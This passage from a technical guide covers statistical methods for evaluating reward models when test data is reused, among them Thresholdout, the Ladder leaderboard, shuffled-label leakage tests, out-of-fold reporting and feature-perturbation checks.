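*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduced the reusable holdout, with an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each model the developer submits, Thresholdout computes accuracy on both the training set and the holdout. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold plus random noise, it returns the training figure, and the developer learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure plus noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it returns nothing more.

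To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues simulated 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label. An analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on an ordinary holdout was above 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04, prevented this overfitting.

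A reward model that has memorised its labels would waste the budget. If it is right on 95% of training pairs and 70% of new ones, the gap exceeds the threshold on every submission. Dwork and colleagues note that the proof works with any estimate in place of the training accuracy, so the developer can supply the out-of-fold accuracy.

Precision is a more serious limitation. With a threshold of 0.04, the reported accuracy can be off by four points, twice the gain the developer hopes to detect. The theorem's formula also requires about 86 million holdout pairs to guarantee an error of at most four points with 95% probability, given 100 submissions and a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend the values in the proof for direct use and chose less cautious ones for their experiment. With 4,000 pairs, Thresholdout is a sensible precaution without a guarantee.

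*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler method for competition leaderboards. It reports a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. A version that needs no tuning sets the margin at $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of test items and $s$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item difference in error between the new submission and the previous best. If two reward models disagree on 10% of 4,000 pairs, the margin is about 0.5 percentage points, or 20 pairs.

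Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against an attack on 4,000 hidden labels. The attacker submits random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. By a normal approximation, 1,000 submissions would raise the vote's score to about 61% on an ordinary leaderboard, even though the attacker knows nothing about the task. Under the Ladder, the attacker's score stayed within the range that chance would produce. Blum and Hardt also reran a Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, in which little overfitting had occurred, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard.

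With the Ladder, a developer can't tell whether a version that fails to win was slightly or much worse. The worst-case bound on the Ladder's error is also loose, because it shrinks only with the cube root of $n$. Ignoring constants, the bound is about 15 points for 100 submissions on 4,000 pairs. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for the guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts people use. A company should therefore run one Ladder for all its teams.

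For a small reward-modelling project, the Ladder is the more practical choice. The developer could run it on half of the sealed pairs during development and keep the other half for the final comparison. Using only half the pairs in that comparison would raise the standard error of the gain from 0.5 to 0.7 points.

Sharing a test set also makes false successes tend to happen together. *Data Reuse and the Long Shadow of Error* (Dale, Rodu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for medical registries. If 20 teams each test a useless correction at the 5% level, there will be one false success on average, whether or not they share the data. But in the extreme case of sharing, there is a 5% chance that all 20 teams succeed at once. Giving each team its own pairs prevents this but requires a central record of who has used what, which the list in step 1 can provide.

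### Running the pipeline on shuffled labels

The random-number test from brain imaging adapts easily to preference data. The developer tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the chosen and rejected responses, then reruns the procedure from step 4. Both final models should be right on about 50% of the sealed pairs, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who reproduce published models, treats performance well above chance in such a test as a sign of leakage or a coding error.

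For example, suppose the developer mistakenly uses the final model to relabel the sealed set too. Flipping the 5% of sealed pairs with the lowest gaps makes 200 wrong predictions count as right, so accuracy on pure noise rises from 50% to 55%. On real labels, the same mistake would look like a successful correction.

The rerun has to include every step that uses labels. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) simulated studies of 40 people with no real effect, in which an analyst picked the best of eight models. When the labels were shuffled only after the model was chosen, the test raised a false alarm in 24% of studies instead of the intended 5%. Repeating the model choice for every shuffle lowered the rate to 4%. The 24% and 4% are approximate because each comes from 30 or fewer simulated studies.

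One shuffle is enough to reveal a large error, but a formal test at the 5% level needs at least 19 shuffles, which means 133 training runs in the example. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a shortcut for a last layer whose predictions are linear in the labels, as in least squares. After one initial calculation, each new shuffle takes a single matrix multiplication. The shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression, so it doesn't work for a Bradley–Terry model either.

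Shuffling misses any fault that depends on the real labels. It destroys a shared preference for long answers, so it can't reveal that relabelling strengthens that preference. Nor can it reveal that the underlying language model has already seen the true labels. It also misses duplicates that the developer hasn't found. If one copy of a pair is in the training set and another is in the sealed set, and each gets its own coin toss, memorising one no longer helps with the other, so known duplicates should share a toss. *bioLeak* (2026), an auditing tool for biomedical models, can take groups into account when it shuffles, and it searches for near-duplicates separately. Alve notes that the test also can't account for choices people made after seeing earlier results, unless the developer reruns those choices too.

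### Reporting reused and out-of-fold results together

The developer can also estimate the optimism from results the procedure already produces, by subtracting the fold models' accuracy on the pairs left out of their training from a model's accuracy on its own training pairs. This slightly overstates the optimism because the fold models were trained on less data. The developer can check a correction the same way, by reporting its gain on the pairs used to fit it beside its gain on pairs left out of the fit.

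Sometimes the comparison shows that reuse did little harm. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise therapeutic techniques in a chatbot's conversations, and their in-sample and out-of-fold scores differed by at most 0.006 in any category. The paper also divided 4,549 trusted labels into separate parts for fitting the calibration, estimating error rates and validating the result. In the validation part, one technique's estimated frequency was still 25.0% after calibration, while the observed rate was 15.6%. Checking against the labels used for fitting would probably have missed this error, since isotonic regression matches their average by construction.

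A small gap can be hard to detect. In the image tests described earlier, Chopra could confirm a shortfall in only eight of 27 conditions, even with 2,048 simulated samples for each. More importantly, comparing in-sample and out-of-fold figures misses errors that raise both equally, such as a preference for length, a shared annotator habit or an undetected duplicate. Trying 50 corrections and reporting the one with the best out-of-fold result would also raise both figures. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) recommends cross-fitting but warns that items from the same source are on both sides of every split, so it also tests on an entire dataset that it left out.

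### Altering irrelevant features of test items

To find faults that random splits can't reveal, a developer can change something in the test items that shouldn't affect which response is better, as Zhilin Wang did by deleting JudgeBench's repeated letters. The developer could also reorder the options in a multiple-choice question, remove formatting or add harmless padding to the shorter response. If accuracy falls much more for the corrected model than for the uncorrected one, the correction has probably made the model more dependent on the feature that was changed.

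The comparison with another model matters because a language model that rewrites responses leaves traces of its own style, which may affect a reward model's scores. When they built BiasReducer, Liu and colleagues trained a separate component to capture whatever all their rewrites had in common, so that it wouldn't be mistaken for length or confidence. A simpler control is to have the same language model paraphrase the responses without changing the feature.

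This check needs a fair number of items. If rewriting 500 pairs changes whether the model is right on 10% of them, the change in accuracy has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a drop of less than about three points could be chance. The check also tests only the features that someone thought to alter. Changing the wording and layout won't reveal that a reward model has memorised the correct answer to a test question. If the developer adjusts the model in response to the results, both the altered items and the originals become development data, and the next evaluation needs new items.
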